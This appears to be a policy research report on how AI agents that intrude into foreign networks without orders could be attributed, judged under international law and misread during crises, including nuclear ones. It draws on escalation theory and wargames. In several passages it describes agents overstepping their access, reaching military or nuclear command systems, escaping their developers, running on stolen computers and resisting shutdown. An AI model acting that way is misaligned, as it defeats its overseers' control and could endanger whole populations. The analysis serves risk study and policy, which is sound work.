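A home state cannot use these gaps in its own law to excuse a breach of its international obligations. If a government had a duty to stop a developer, it could not defend its failure by arguing that its hacking offences require intent. Convicting the developer, however, would not make the intrusion the state's act.

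### What the target state may do in return

The target state may protest, demand an explanation, expel diplomats or ban the developer's products, provided that no treaty forbids it. It does not need to prove a wrongful act first, so these are the safest responses while nobody knows whether anyone ordered the intrusion.

Countermeasures must meet stricter conditions. They are acts that would normally be unlawful, such as freezing another state's assets in breach of an agreement, which a wronged state may take to make the wrongdoer stop or pay for the damage, but not to punish it. They must be proportionate, reversible as far as possible, and must not involve the threat or use of force. The target must first demand that the home state meet its obligations, and must offer to negotiate. Above all, the target may use countermeasures only against a state that has committed a wrongful act.

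| Origin of the intrusion | May the target take countermeasures against the home state? |
|---|---|
| A private developer's test | Only if the home state failed in a duty of its own, such as due diligence |
| A test under a defence contract | Only if the state controlled the intrusion or the company exercised its authority, or if the state failed in a duty of its own |
| An agency's agent that exceeded its orders | Yes, if the intrusion broke an obligation |
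| A private intrusion whose data the state keeps | Probably not for the intrusion itself, unless the state clearly adopts it |

The target rarely knows at first which of these it is facing, and good faith does not excuse a wrong guess. The Commission wrote that a state taking countermeasures "acts at its peril" and may be responsible for its own wrongful conduct if it has misjudged the situation. Countermeasures against the developer's home state would likewise be unlawful if a third state had sent the agent under a false flag.

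The plea of necessity does not require the other state to have done anything wrong, so it suits an accident better. In 1967 the Liberian tanker Torrey Canyon ran aground off Cornwall, outside British territorial waters, and its oil threatened the coast. After other methods had failed, Britain bombed the wreck to burn the oil, and no state protested. A government might use similar reasoning to justify breaking into a foreign data centre and shutting down an agent that was about to disable its power grid.

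Under Article 25, a state can plead necessity only if its act was the sole way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent danger and did not seriously harm an essential interest of the other state. Breaking into the developer's data centre would not meet the first condition if the developer could stop the agent after a phone call. The plea also fails if the state contributed to the danger, and a home state might argue that the grid operator contributed by leaving a password exposed. The state that invokes necessity is not the only judge of whether these conditions are met.

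Force is lawful only in self-defence against an armed attack or with the UN Security Council's approval. The International Court of Justice counts only the gravest uses of force as armed attacks, although the United States has long rejected that distinction. Buchan argues that an intrusion that causes no damage is not a use of force. A government that bombed a data centre because an agent had entered its power grid would probably break the UN Charter, even if it had traced the agent correctly.

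A state would be in a worse position if it were mistaken about who was responsible. In 2003 the International Court of Justice rejected the American claim that destroying Iranian oil platforms in the 1980s was self-defence, partly because the United States had not proved that Iran was behind a missile strike on an American-flagged tanker.

Lawyers have written little about states that mistakenly use force in self-defence. In July 1988 the American warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner after mistaking it for a fighter, killing all 290 people on board. Iran argued before the International Court of Justice that misidentifying the aircraft would not have made the attack "any less unlawful". The two governments settled in 1996, and the court never ruled on that argument.

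## How a misread intrusion could worsen a crisis

A government that retaliates against the wrong state may break international law, but it could take that risk if it thought waiting would be worse. Strategists have studied the fear of waiting too long since the early nuclear age. They wrote about bombers, submarines and, later, human hackers, but much of their reasoning also applies to a government that finds an AI agent in its networks during a crisis.

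### Fear of a first strike

Two adversaries that both want to avoid war can still be tempted to attack, because each fears that the other will attack first. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, Schelling (1958) examined whether a "multiplier" effect could put two rational players in this position. A small suspicion makes one side slightly more likely to strike. The other side knows this and becomes more likely to strike too, which gives the first side more reason for its suspicion.

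A stray AI agent could raise the first suspicion. Suppose the target state finds the agent in its power grid and puts its air force on alert. The developer's home state knows it sent no agent, and may not yet have heard that a company's agent escaped. Its officials see an alert with no apparent cause, fear an attack and put their own forces on alert. The target state takes this as confirmation that the agent was part of a plan. By then, stopping the agent might not end the crisis, because each government is reacting to the other's forces.

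How much a misread intrusion worsens a crisis depends on whether the government that finds it would benefit from striking first. A government would gain nothing by attacking early over an intruder reading its health statistics, but it might if it expected to lose its power grid.

### Escalation that nobody chose

The political scientist Barry Posen warned in *Inadvertent Nuclear War?* (1982) that a conventional war could turn nuclear by driving leaders toward decisions that they "neither intend nor wish to make". In the standard example, one side's ordinary military operations damage or threaten the other side's nuclear forces. The attacker is only trying to win the conventional war, but the victim believes that it is losing its nuclear deterrent. In *Inadvertent Escalation* (1992), Posen called such escalation a natural accompaniment of conventional war, distinct from both mindless accident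 and deliberate choice.

Posen's theory fits an intrusion by a spy agency's AI agent quite well. The agency sends the agent to copy files, which it considers routine, but the victim sees preparation for an attack. The theory fits an unordered intrusion less well, because no official chose even the first step. Such a crisis is harder to manage in one respect, because a government that does not know about an intrusion cannot call it off the way a general can call off an operation after learning that it has alarmed the enemy.

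### The cybersecurity dilemma

A security dilemma arises when one state's efforts to protect itself make another state feel less safe. Buchanan applied the idea to hacking in *The Cybersecurity Dilemma*. He argues that governments sometimes break into foreign networks for defensive reasons, and that the victims are unlikely to see the intrusions as defensive.

In an interview with Sebenius (2017), Buchanan gave the example of American spies who hacked Chinese hackers to learn how they worked. According to a Council on Foreign Relations article, the National Security Agency got into computers the Chinese operators were using and found information on their tools, past victims and future targets. This helped the United States defend itself. But if China had discovered the intrusion, it could reasonably have wondered whether the Americans also meant to disable its hacking units.

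Buchanan and Fiona Cunningham examined the problem in more detail in *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* (2020). A state can build and test a missile at home, but it usually has to prepare a powerful cyberattack inside the enemy's network, months or years ahead. Spies need the same access. An intruder can also change its purpose without the victim noticing, and there is some evidence that the hackers behind Ukraine's 2015 blackout were at first only spying. The victim therefore has little reason to rely on an intruder's promise only to spy, even if the promise is sincere.

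A developer that never wanted access can offer somewhat better reassurance than a spy agency, because it can describe everything its agent did, while an agency would lose its access by revealing where it had been. But the agent may have saved the target's passwords in the company's files, and the intelligence service of the company's home state could try to get them. Even a target state that fully believed the intrusion was an accident would have reason to worry until it had replaced the passwords and fixed the flaw that let the agent in.

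Buchanan and Cunningham give several reasons why leaders in a crisis might assume the worst. They may fear losing a military advantage if they wait, and the crisis has already given them reason to think the rival is hostile. Research by the political scientist Rose McDermott also suggests that angry people take more risks and that surprised people may be readier to see an act as deliberate. This is especially relevant to AI agents, because shocked leaders would find it hard to consider that nobody meant to cause the intrusion.

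Senior officials may also find an intrusion alarming when their own specialists consider it routine. During Moonlight Maze, the Russian spying campaign of the late 1990s, Deputy Defence Secretary John Hamre told members of Congress that the United States was "in the middle of a cyber war". The hackers were stealing information, and the two countries did not go to war.

### When nuclear and conventional forces share systems

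The most dangerous place for a stray agent would be nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the systems that warn leaders of an attack and carry their orders to nuclear forces. Some of its satellites, radars and communication links also serve conventional forces. *Escalation Through Entanglement* (Acton, 2018) warned that non-nuclear weapons increasingly threatened these shared systems. An attacker might disable a satellite to win a conventional battle and unintentionally weaken its enemy's ability to detect a nuclear strike.

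James Acton, who co-directs the nuclear programme at the Carnegie Endowment, wrote in 2019 that cost-cutting since the Cold War had left the American system with fewer backups. He also noted in *For Better or for Worse* (2019) that China, Russia and the United States were all developing plans for conventional war that included attacks on shared systems. According to Defense News' *Why the Pentagon must think harder about inadvertent escalation*, the Pentagon's 2019 report on China's armed forces acknowledged a version of this danger, saying that attacks on command centres for conventional missiles could create pressure to use nuclear weapons before losing them.

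*Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation* (Acton, 2020) describes three new ways that hacking could lead to the same mistake. A state could take spying on its nuclear systems for an attack, malicious software could spread into those systems from a conventional military network, or a third country's intrusion could look like the work of the rival in the crisis. An AI agent could also reach nuclear systems from another network without any software spreading on its own. It might enter a contractor's office network, find a password for a military system and use it simply because it works.

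A state's likely reaction to an intrusion depends on what it already fears. China and Russia worry that the United States could destroy or paralyse their nuclear forces, so an intruder in their command systems might make them think they had to use their weapons or lose them. The United States is more confident that its forces would survive. But if it thought Russia was attacking its early-warning system, it might conclude that Russia was trying to weaken American missile defences before launching nuclear weapons. American nuclear policy in 2018 explicitly kept open the option of responding with nuclear weapons to non-nuclear attacks on such systems.

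A government might even blame an intruder for damage the intruder had not done. Acton points out that operators who fear hackers may mistake an ordinary malfunction for an attack, particularly if they would otherwise get the blame for it. An agent that had only read a few files could thus be held responsible for a radar that failed because of its age.

Other analysts think the whole theory exaggerates the danger. Kroenig and Massa, in *Are dual-capable weapon systems destabilizing?*, call "use it or lose it" a false logic and point out that states have often used systems with both nuclear and conventional roles without causing nuclear escalation. Their argument is strong for countries with missile submarines at sea, which could still retaliate after a first strike and so have little reason to hurry. The history they cite is less reassuring about intrusions, because using a dual-capable bomber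 in a conventional war is quite different from discovering an intruder in the network used to command it.

An agent would also have trouble getting into nuclear networks, which are among the most secure anywhere. Parts of the American system are so old that hackers have few ways in, although their replacements will have more connections. Three Russian experts, including a former general in the missile forces, judged their own country's systems too isolated to hack, but another called cyber weapons "probably the most dangerous development" among the new non-nuclear threats.

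### Accidental contact and loss of control

People tend to describe two situations as AI running out of control, though they would create different problems in a crisis. An agent could enter a nuclear command system while its developer was still able to switch it off, or it could permanently escape its developer and never go near a military network.

The main difficulty with accidental contact is time. A missile launched from Russia would take about 25 minutes to reach the United States, and leaders who suspected that an intruder was blinding their early-warning system might not wait for a company to check its records. The intruder might well be a spy agency's AI agent that had strayed from its task. If agents make it cheaper to hack military networks, governments will probably do it more often, and each operation could enter the wrong system. Agencies also have less experience with agent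 failures than with failures of ordinary malware.

If the loss of control lasted, proving that it was real would be a bigger problem than lack of time. If the agent were running on stolen or rented computers in several countries, the developer could only say that it was trying to stop the agent, while the target state would see the intrusions continue. A rival state could easily suspect that the claim of lost control was an excuse to let the agent carry on. Shutting the agent down could require cloud companies and police forces in both countries to cooperate when their governments trusted each other least.

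Such an agent would have to find enough computing power and keep pursuing its goal while developers and governments tried to disable it. Accidental contact with government systems requires much less and is the more immediate worry because it has already happened.

### What the choice of target would seem to signal

A government that knew only which organisation an agent had entered would still draw conclusions about the agent's purpose. The table gives the likely first explanation in calm times and the worst one that leaders might take seriously in a crisis. The last column is a judgement based on how much the government might lose by waiting.

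| Target | Likely first explanation | Worst explanation in a crisis | Pressure to act quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministry | Spying | The rival knows the government's plans | Low |
| Defence contractor | Theft of weapon designs | Someone has tampered with weapons or their parts | Moderate |
| Central bank | Theft or spying | The rival is about to stop payments and cause panic | Moderate |
| Power grid | Preparation for sabotage | A blackout will accompany a military attack | High |
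| NC3 | Preparation to disable nuclear forces | A nuclear first strike is coming | Very high |

Governments have long dealt with spies in ministries and defence companies. In 2015 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that their countries would not steal commercial secrets by hacking. Three years later, an American counterintelligence centre found that Chinese hackers were mostly attacking defence contractors and technology companies. Washington could therefore explain an intrusion at a missile manufacturer as spying, but would be more alarmed if the intruder had altered something.

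An intrusion into a central bank is more ambiguous because central banks attract thieves as well as spies. In 2016 hackers stole $81 million from Bangladesh's central bank, and American investigators blamed North Korea. The thief was apparently a state, but it was after money. A government might suspect theft before sabotage, unless the agent had gone straight for the systems that settle payments between banks.

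Buchanan and Cunningham regard an intrusion into industrial control systems as a hint, but not proof, that the intruder is preparing an attack. An AI agent's choice of target is a weaker hint, but leaders who fear a blackout might overlook the difference. Which system the agent enters also matters more than which organisation owns it. An agent in a defence ministry's recruitment website would cause embarrassment, while one in the same ministry's air defence network could belong in the bottom row.

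### When a government would retaliate

A simple calculation can show why a government might wait one month and retaliate the next on the same evidence. Let *p* be the probability the government assigns to the intrusion being hostile, *C* the harm from retaliating wrongly, and *L* the harm from failing to respond to a real attack.

If the government retaliates, it makes a mistake with probability 1 − *p*, so its expected loss is (1 − *p*) × *C*. If it holds back, its expected loss is *p* × *L*. Retaliating looks better when *p* × *L* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *C*, or equivalently when *p* is greater than *C*/(*C* + *L*).

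Suppose that in calm times *C* is 80 and *L* is 20, so the threshold is 80/100, or 0.8. In a crisis, failing to respond to a real attack could mean losing a war, so *L* rises to 120 and the threshold falls to 80/200, or 0.4. The beliefs below come from the earlier example, where after the developer's denial the suspicious rival still saw a 73 percent chance that somebody had ordered the intrusion and the trusting ally saw an 18 percent chance. All the figures are illustrative.

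| | Calm times | Crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of retaliating wrongly (*C*) | 80 | 80 |
| Loss from not responding to a real attack (*L*) | 20 | 120 |
| Threshold | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Rival, with a belief of 0.73 | Holds back | Retaliates |
| Ally, with a belief of 0.18 | Holds back | Holds back |

The rival knows the same things about the agent in both columns, but it retaliates in the crisis because it has become more afraid of doing too little. A commentary in War on the Rocks, an American defence publication, warns more generally that accidents are especially likely to escalate where states fear under-reacting more than over-reacting.

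Even a moderate crisis could change the rival's decision. With *C* at 80, the rival would retaliate once *L* exceeded 30, while the ally would hold back until *L* exceeded 360. A crisis might also change their beliefs. If it lowered the rival's estimate of the chance of an accident before the denial from 20 percent to 10, the rival's belief after the denial would be about 0.86, which is above even the calm threshold.

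The calculation probably overstates the likelihood of retaliation, partly because it treats every ordered intrusion as an attack. If the rival thought that half of all ordered intrusions were only spying, it would put the probability of an attack at about 0.36 and would hold back even in the crisis. But leaders who cannot tell spying from preparation for an attack, the difficulty Buchanan describes, may use the calculation's higher figure.

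Mistaken retaliation would probably also do more harm in a crisis, because against a nuclear power it could start the war that both sides were trying to avoid. If that harm, *C*, rose above 320 while *L* was 120, the rival would hold back again. A higher *C* favors holding back and a higher *L* favors retaliating, so leaders who think mainly about one of them will reach a different decision from leaders who think about both.

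Governments can also disconnect the network, run pumps and switches by hand, or demand an explanation while they investigate. Each of these options can reduce the loss from waiting and so raise the threshold. A grid operator with tested backups would give its government more time, regardless of who sent the agent.

### Why hacking has rarely led to force

Governments have hacked each other for decades and have rarely responded with military force. Borghard and Lonergan (2019), in *Cyber Operations as Imperfect Tools of Escalation*, cite a survey by Brandon Valeriano, Benjamin Jensen and Ryan Maness of incidents between rival states from 2000 to 2014. In that survey, rivals tended to respond only to minor incidents, usually in kind and at most one step more or less severely.

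Borghard and Lonergan mention two cases in which a state responded to hacking with force: an American drone campaign against the Islamic State in 2015 and an Israeli air strike on Hamas hackers in 2019. Both enemies were non-state groups, and neither response widened the conflict.

They explain the record largely by the limits of hacking. A state that wants to retaliate by hacking needs access to a suitable target, which can take months to obtain, and tools that work on that target's equipment. Both can become useless when the enemy updates its software. General Paul Nakasone, then head of US Cyber Command, said in 2019 that its tools rarely lasted six months. Using a tool also reveals it, and spies may lose a source of information as a result.

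The damage from cyberattacks has also been limited. The 2015 attack on Ukraine's grid cut off power to 225,000 customers for several hours and reportedly killed no one. Borghard and Lonergan compare this with a much worse case, Hurricane Sandy, which left more than 8.5 million Americans without power in 2012. About 50 people died because of the long outages. A cyberattack with the same effect would be a disaster, but far less deadly than even a limited conventional war. No state treated NotPetya as an act of war, although it caused an estimated $10 billion in damage.

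Uncertainty may have helped to keep the peace. The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, describes a growing body of research in which ambiguity and plausible deniability give governments room to settle a crisis short of war. Hacking can also replace a more violent response. In June 2019, after Iran had shot down an American drone, President Trump cancelled air strikes that might have killed about 150 people, but he allowed a cyber operation against Iranian computers. Iran did not respond violently. Lonergan argues in *The Cyber-Escalation Fallacy* that cyber operations can limit the risk of conflict as much as increase it.

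An intrusion that no government ordered might give both states an even better way to back down. The target state could blame a careless company, ban its products and demand an apology. The company's home state could open an investigation without admitting to an attack. Both could accept this story even if they privately doubted it. Buchanan and Cunningham note that uncertainty about an intruder's intentions could also help moderates in government build support for restraint.

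This is a strong argument for caution about predicting war from a single intrusion. Its main weakness is that the evidence comes mostly from periods without an acute crisis between great powers. In 2020 Buchanan and Cunningham found no military crisis between the United States and China since both developed offensive cyber capabilities in the mid-2000s. The American war with Iran in 2026 is a harder test. Trump did not blame Iran for the attacks on Minnesota's water systems, but the two countries were already fighting, so this is little evidence about whether an intrusion could start a war.

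Jason Healey and Robert Jervis tried to reconcile the two sides in *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability* (2020). They accept that hacking relieves tension in calm times, because it gives leaders a way to act without killing anyone, but they expect the effect to reverse in an acute crisis. If war seems likely anyway, a government may want to use its cyber weapons before the enemy finds and blocks them, and it will be more suspicious of any intruder in its own networks. Healey and Jervis compare this pressure to act early to the mobilisation timetables that hurried Europe into the First World War.

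Their warning is partly conjecture, since no crisis has yet tested it. But Borghard and Lonergan make a similar exception. They see the greatest danger when the stakes are high and at least one side wants to escalate, because a government that cannot do enough damage by hacking may turn to force. The two camps therefore disagree less about a severe crisis than their papers' titles suggest.

The broader debate remains open, and Healey and Singh (2025), in *Amplifiers and Dampeners of Cyber Escalation*, still called it one of the most important in the field. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that American plans for pre-emptive cyber operations could provoke the escalation that had so far been absent. Healey and Snyder (2026), in *Persistent Engagement and the Illusion of Cyber Equilibrium*, reviewed eight years of a more aggressive American strategy and concluded that disrupting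 adversaries may harm them but is unlikely to bring long-term stability.

### Whether AI agents weaken that record

Borghard and Lonergan's argument depends partly on hacking being slow. Rivals have to stop and rebuild their access between attacks, which gives both sides time to calm down. AI agents could shorten these pauses. The models in Booz Allen's laboratory needed only minutes to get from the edge of a network to its industrial controls. Finding out who sent an agent can still take days or weeks, so a government could have less time to respond before any damage is done, while being just as unsure who was responsible.

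The argument about limited damage is stronger. Getting into a power company's network is easier than knowing how to wreck its equipment, and Dragos found in the Monterrey case that AI had given the attacker no new industrial capabilities. Speed can even reduce the pressure on leaders if the agent finishes before anybody notices, as happened in Australia.

The number of agents may matter more than their speed. Suppose that stray agents enter a country's sensitive networks independently of each other, at a steady average rate of *r* per year, and that a crisis lasts a fraction *t* of a year. The chance of at least one intrusion during the crisis is 1 − e^(−*rt*). For a two-week crisis, that chance is about 7 percent at two intrusions a year and about 60 percent at 24 a year. Most of these intrusions would probably be harmless, but a government already expecting an attack would have to judge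 each one it found.

Agents also don't time their actions around political tensions. A cautious leader can tell a spy agency to stay out of a rival's networks during a tense week, and Acton recommends that the American president personally decide on any cyber operation that would directly affect another country's nuclear systems. An AI company's test goes through no such review. The staff who start it may not know that a crisis has begun, and they have no reason to expect their agent to enter a foreign power grid.

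Defenders search their networks more carefully in a crisis, as Buchanan and Cunningham point out, so they may find an agent that got in months earlier. Records showing that it arrived before the crisis would reassure them only a little, because a saboteur would also have started months ahead.

More accidents could also make governments calmer. If the suspicious rival had seen enough of them to start with even odds that nobody had ordered an intrusion, the same denial would leave its belief in a hostile act at 0.4 instead of 0.73. That is the crisis threshold in the example, so slightly more experience of harmless accidents would lead it to hold back. But real accidents also make a false claim of an accident more believable, and a rival that understood this would give the next denial less weight.

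## What wargames and surveys found about ambiguous attacks

No real case has established how a government would respond if it found an intruder in its networks during a severe crisis. Researchers have therefore used invented crises, either in wargames, where players act as officials, or in survey experiments, where different groups read slightly different versions of the same story. Few of these studies involve AI agents, but several deal with problems a stray agent would raise, such as an attack by an unknown party or a deadly accident caused by a rival's machine.

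### An attack with three suspects

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes the closest match to an intrusion that nobody ordered, an exercise called Robot Insurgency. The American research organisation RAND ran it four times over two months, starting in spring 2025. Players acted as the senior officials who advise the US president on national security. In the first of two turns, they learned that a massive cyberattack had struck vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the country, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. Other countries had reported similar attacks. The briefing did not identify the attacker.

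The players' preferred response depended on whom they suspected.

| Suspect | Response players favoured | What it required of China |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and move first in places such as the Taiwan Strait | Nothing; China would be the enemy |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Membership, if possible |
| AI agents that nobody controlled | Lock down networks quickly to stop the agents spreading | Rapid cooperation |

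Players thought the United States had to choose between these responses, because it could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its help. A wrong guess would therefore do serious harm. If nobody controlled the agents, mobilising would antagonise a country whose help the United States needed to contain them.

The players did find some steps that made sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised. But they worried about further attacks, and said that uncertainty about whether more would come would push them towards more aggressive responses. The same pressure lowered the threshold for retaliation in the earlier calculation.

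In the second turn, set a week later, the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack and were now taking over factories. Players in all four runs then said it was vital to cooperate with other countries, including China. They wanted a back channel to Beijing for such emergencies and some way to tell whether an agent's attack was accidental or intentional.

The exercise made this change of mind much easier than it would be in reality, because the briefing told players that the agents were acting on their own. A real government might have only a foreign company's claim that this was so, and the exercise did not test whether players would have believed one. The simulated attack was also far more destructive than any known intrusion by an agent without orders.

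Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former government officials, and 11 of those 17 took part in the same run. The rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere, chosen partly for their familiarity with AI, so they may have thought of runaway agents sooner than a typical group of ministers would. Smith and colleagues do not report how many players favoured each response. Their account is good evidence that officials would want to identify the culprit before choosing a response, but it cannot show how likely they would be to choose war. RAND did not design the exercise to measure that, and Girven wrote that the goal of the wider series of 52 runs across nine scenarios was preparedness, not prediction.

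### Access to nuclear command systems

*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) tested the "use it or lose it" theory of nuclear escalation. The study had 580 players in 115 teams, at sites including the US Naval War College, Stanford University, Norway, Thailand and Argentina. Each team acted as the cabinet of a fictional nuclear power. In the first scenario, an equally strong neighbour stirred up an uprising in a border region and declared the region its own. In the second, the neighbour invaded and was considering using nuclear weapons first.

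The researchers randomly gave teams different information about the two countries' nuclear command systems (NC3). Some teams had an exploit, a way to hack the neighbour's NC3 and stop it from launching nuclear weapons. Some had a vulnerability, meaning they received intelligence reports that the neighbour could do the same to them. Others had both or neither.

| | Exploit and vulnerability | Exploit only | Vulnerability only | Neither |
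|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put nuclear forces on alert, first scenario | 38% | 41% | 28% | 28% |
| Used the exploit, second scenario | 92% | 82% | Had none | Had none |
| Used nuclear weapons, second scenario | 11% | 21% | 0% | 0% |

No team used nuclear weapons in the first scenario. In the second, teams with only a vulnerability were the least likely to put their nuclear forces on alert. Many players on those teams said the vulnerability had made them more restrained, some because they doubted that their own weapons would work.

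The exploit had the opposite effect, making teams more likely to plan attacks on the neighbour's nuclear forces, often by combining hacking with air strikes or other conventional attacks. Teams that had it seemed overconfident, since the researchers had described the exploit and the vulnerability in almost the same cautious terms. In the second scenario, over 30 percent of the teams without an exploit included one in their plans anyway.

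Too few teams used nuclear weapons for the exact percentages to mean much. If the groups were about equal in size, 21 percent was roughly six teams and 11 percent roughly three. But if having an exploit made no difference, the chance that all nine teams would have had one is only about 1 in 500.

These results are partly reassuring about a stray agent, because they suggest that a government that discovered an intruder in its NC3 might become more cautious, contrary to what the theory of first strikes predicts. But the players had only heard that a known rival could attack their systems. They had not found an intruder already inside or had to work out who sent it.

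Some teams also responded to the vulnerability by automating the decision to launch nuclear weapons or delegating it to lower-level commanders, which would make an accident much more dangerous. One team told its commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a successful attack on its NC3, even if no nuclear attack had taken place. Under such orders, a stray agent that disrupted the command network could trigger a nuclear launch before any leader had asked where the agent came from.

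The overconfidence finding matters for the developer's home state. If a company told its government that an agent had accidentally found a way into a rival's NC3, the government would have the kind of exploit that most players could not resist using in a severe crisis. It might be tempted to use the exploit even if it had no part in the original intrusion.

The game also offers some support for Healey and Jervis's idea that hacking is calming in mild crises and dangerous in acute ones. In the first scenario, teams that were themselves vulnerable used their exploit about half as often as teams that were not, but this restraint disappeared in the second scenario.

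Schneider and colleagues deliberately made the exploit and the vulnerability more powerful than real ones are likely to be. The teams wrote plans, but no opponent responded to them, so overconfident players never saw an attack fail. About 71 percent of the players were American, and only about one in six had expertise in nuclear policy or technology.

### Deadly accidents involving a rival's machine

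A government may want to punish someone for an intrusion even if it believes the intrusion was an accident. In *Algorithms and Influence*, Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg (2022) surveyed American national security experts about an accident in which a rival's weapon killed US troops. The experts thought retaliation was more justified when the weapon used AI than when only humans operated it.

The respondents knew whose weapon it was and that the deaths were accidental, so the experiment measured blame and did not test whether experts would believe a denial. The result may have occurred because a state chooses to deploy an unreliable machine, and so seems more responsible for its errors than for a soldier's. If so, the finding applies best to an agent run by a foreign military or spy agency, and less well to a private company's agent, particularly one that has hurt nobody.

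In a second experiment, Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg found that experts were less likely to take military action when AI had analysed the intelligence than when people had. This finding could matter after an intrusion, because investigators may need AI to read thousands of logged actions, as Hugging Face did. Leaders who distrusted the analysis might wait for people to check it, giving a developer more time to come forward.

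In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) put players on the side that had caused an accident. They divided 214 national security experts into 48 teams, which advised the US president during a standoff with Chinese militia boats near Taiwan and recommended rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon. The president used the weapon regardless of their recommendations, and it misfired and killed militia members. The researchers then told some teams that China wanted to escalate and others that it wanted to preserve the status quo.

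China's attitude affected how the teams responded to the accident. The weapon's accuracy and the crew's training also varied between teams, but neither had a detectable effect on the rules the teams had recommended earlier. This is weak evidence of no effect, because an even split would put only 24 teams in each group. If about half the teams normally chose a given option, the groups would have to differ by about 28 percentage points to distinguish the effect clearly from chance.

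Players who had caused an accident adjusted to the victim's behaviour, which is the more useful finding for a developer's home state. If the target state put its forces on alert, officials in the home state might start preparing for a conflict instead of concentrating on explaining the accident.

Stanford's Hoover Institution ran a related game in autumn 2025, in which Americans played Chinese military leaders. *How AI could make wars go nuclear* (Keating, 2026) is a participant's account. The players could switch on an AI system that coordinated the defences of Chinese ships and had reached 95 percent accuracy in tests. Every group insisted that a person approve each shot. In the game, the system still malfunctioned and killed American troops. American politicians then demanded retaliation, and the United States moved towards an alliance with Taiwan.

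The designers scripted the American reaction, so it shows what they considered plausible but is not evidence of how Americans would respond. The players' decision to keep a person in control, however dangerous the crisis became, is better evidence. It suggests that people who have to answer for a machine are wary of letting it act alone. Staff testing an agent at an AI company may feel less pressure to keep a person in control, since they do not expect a mistake to start a war.

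### Retaliation for attacks by hackers

Surveys generally find that the public has little enthusiasm for escalating after a cyberattack. *Frankly, the United States is under attack* (2018), an article on the political science blog The Monkey Cage, reported on crisis games and a survey of 800 people recruited online. About 52 percent of respondents chose to de-escalate, 30 percent chose a minor diplomatic or economic escalation, and 18 percent chose to escalate with offensive action. In the games, players representing Beijing tended to wait, gather intelligence and lobby other governments.

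Those results leave open whether people react mildly because the attack involves hacking or because hacking usually does little damage. Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider separated these explanations by asking Americans about cyber, conventional and nuclear attacks with similar effects. Respondents were less willing to support retaliation by force after a cyberattack. Schneider (2026), in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*, suggests that hacking may not provoke the same emotions as more visible uses of power.

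An intrusion by an AI agent would combine hacking, which people seem to tolerate, with an AI accident, which experts seem to find harder to forgive. Nobody has tested which reaction would be stronger. People would probably tolerate the intrusion if the agent only read files. If it caused a deadly blackout, the public might see it as little different from a malfunctioning weapon.

In a study by Marcelo Leal and Paul Musgrave, Americans were more willing to retaliate for a cyberattack by a state or terrorist group than for one by individuals with no such ties (cited in Sukin and Hedgecock 2026, *Implausible Deniability and Escalation in the Gray Zone*). This suggests that people would demand less from a rival government if they believed a private company had made a mistake, but convincing them of that would be hard.

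Sukin and Hedgecock used survey experiments with cadets at the US Military Academy to study attacks that a state can deny responsibility for. Some of the attacks used hacking, and others used proxies, which are groups that act on a state's behalf. Cadets were more likely to favour escalation after a deniable attack than after an undeniable one, but they preferred less intense responses.

The researchers distinguish deniability from uncertainty. Everyone may know who was behind an attack even if the attacker denies it, as with the Russian soldiers who appeared in Ukraine without insignia. Victims may then feel they have to respond, because ignoring the attack would encourage more of them. A state can also claim that its proxy disobeyed, which closely resembles a claim that a company's agent escaped control. A suspicious government might therefore retaliate mildly even if it half believed the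 company, to discourage its rival from reusing the excuse.

Scott Williamson's surveys, which Sukin and Hedgecock also cite, found that using a proxy reduced blame on the sponsoring state but not the desire to retaliate against the proxy with force. A target state might similarly accept that a rival government had not ordered an intrusion and still insist on punishing the company. Sanctions or prosecution would satisfy that demand more safely than a military response, provided the company's home state did not treat them as an attack on itself.

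### How the results compare with governments' conduct in 2026

Governments in 2026 mostly responded more mildly than these studies suggest. RAND's players said a Chinese attack on American infrastructure would be an act of war. The US government did not officially name a culprit in the weeks after the attacks on Minnesota's water systems, and Taiwan did not publicly accuse anyone of the intrusion that involved its nuclear regulator.

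The difference in damage may explain much of this. RAND's hypothetical attack killed 26 people, while neither of the real attacks is known to have killed anyone. Governments may also have retaliated in secret, which would fit Sukin and Hedgecock's finding that people prefer a limited response when an attack is deniable.

The Minnesota case also shows that leaders can publicly dispute the obvious explanation, an option the studies largely leave out. In a survey experiment, Kreps and Das (*Warring from the virtual to the real*) found that Americans were more supportive of retaliation when both main parties agreed on who was responsible. President Trump and Minnesota's Democratic governor disagreed about whether Iran was responsible, which probably made it easier not to retaliate.

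Australia's response to the Medicare break-in fits the research on blame better. Its leaders blamed OpenAI even though they accepted that nobody had ordered the intrusion. No study predicts how they would have reacted to a Chinese company's agent.

Crisis games run by CSIS, an American think tank, may help explain why AI itself did not cause panic. The games, held in 2023, were randomised, and the players had at least ten years of experience in national security. According to CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability*, different levels of AI capability had no observable effect on the players' strategy. However, the players were considering how widely a rival used AI and did not have to deal with an agent inside their own systems.

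### Why players and respondents may not behave like officials

Players in a game can be bolder than officials, partly because nothing real is at stake. Being given a crisis and a list of possible actions may also make doing nothing feel like a failure to take part. RAND's sessions lasted two hours, and both scenarios in the nuclear game took about three, whereas a real government could wait days for a developer's records or decide not to announce a culprit at all.

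But players can also be too calm. Keating's team made its decisions about Taiwan in a Washington conference room, and none of its members had lost colleagues in the attack or faced a frightened public. If anger makes people take more risks, as Rose McDermott's research suggests, a game that doesn't make players angry will understate the danger. Players who know researchers are watching may also want to appear sensible.

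Wargames reproduce some features of government that surveys lack. Schneider and colleagues argue that hours of discussion and detailed scenarios make games more absorbing, and that teams better reflect how advisers influence a leader. In their nuclear game, a player acting as head of state wanted to use nuclear weapons, and the rest of the team overruled and "impeached" them. In a survey, that player's answer would have stood. But a real head of state may be much harder to overrule, so teams of equals could make governments look more restrained than they are.

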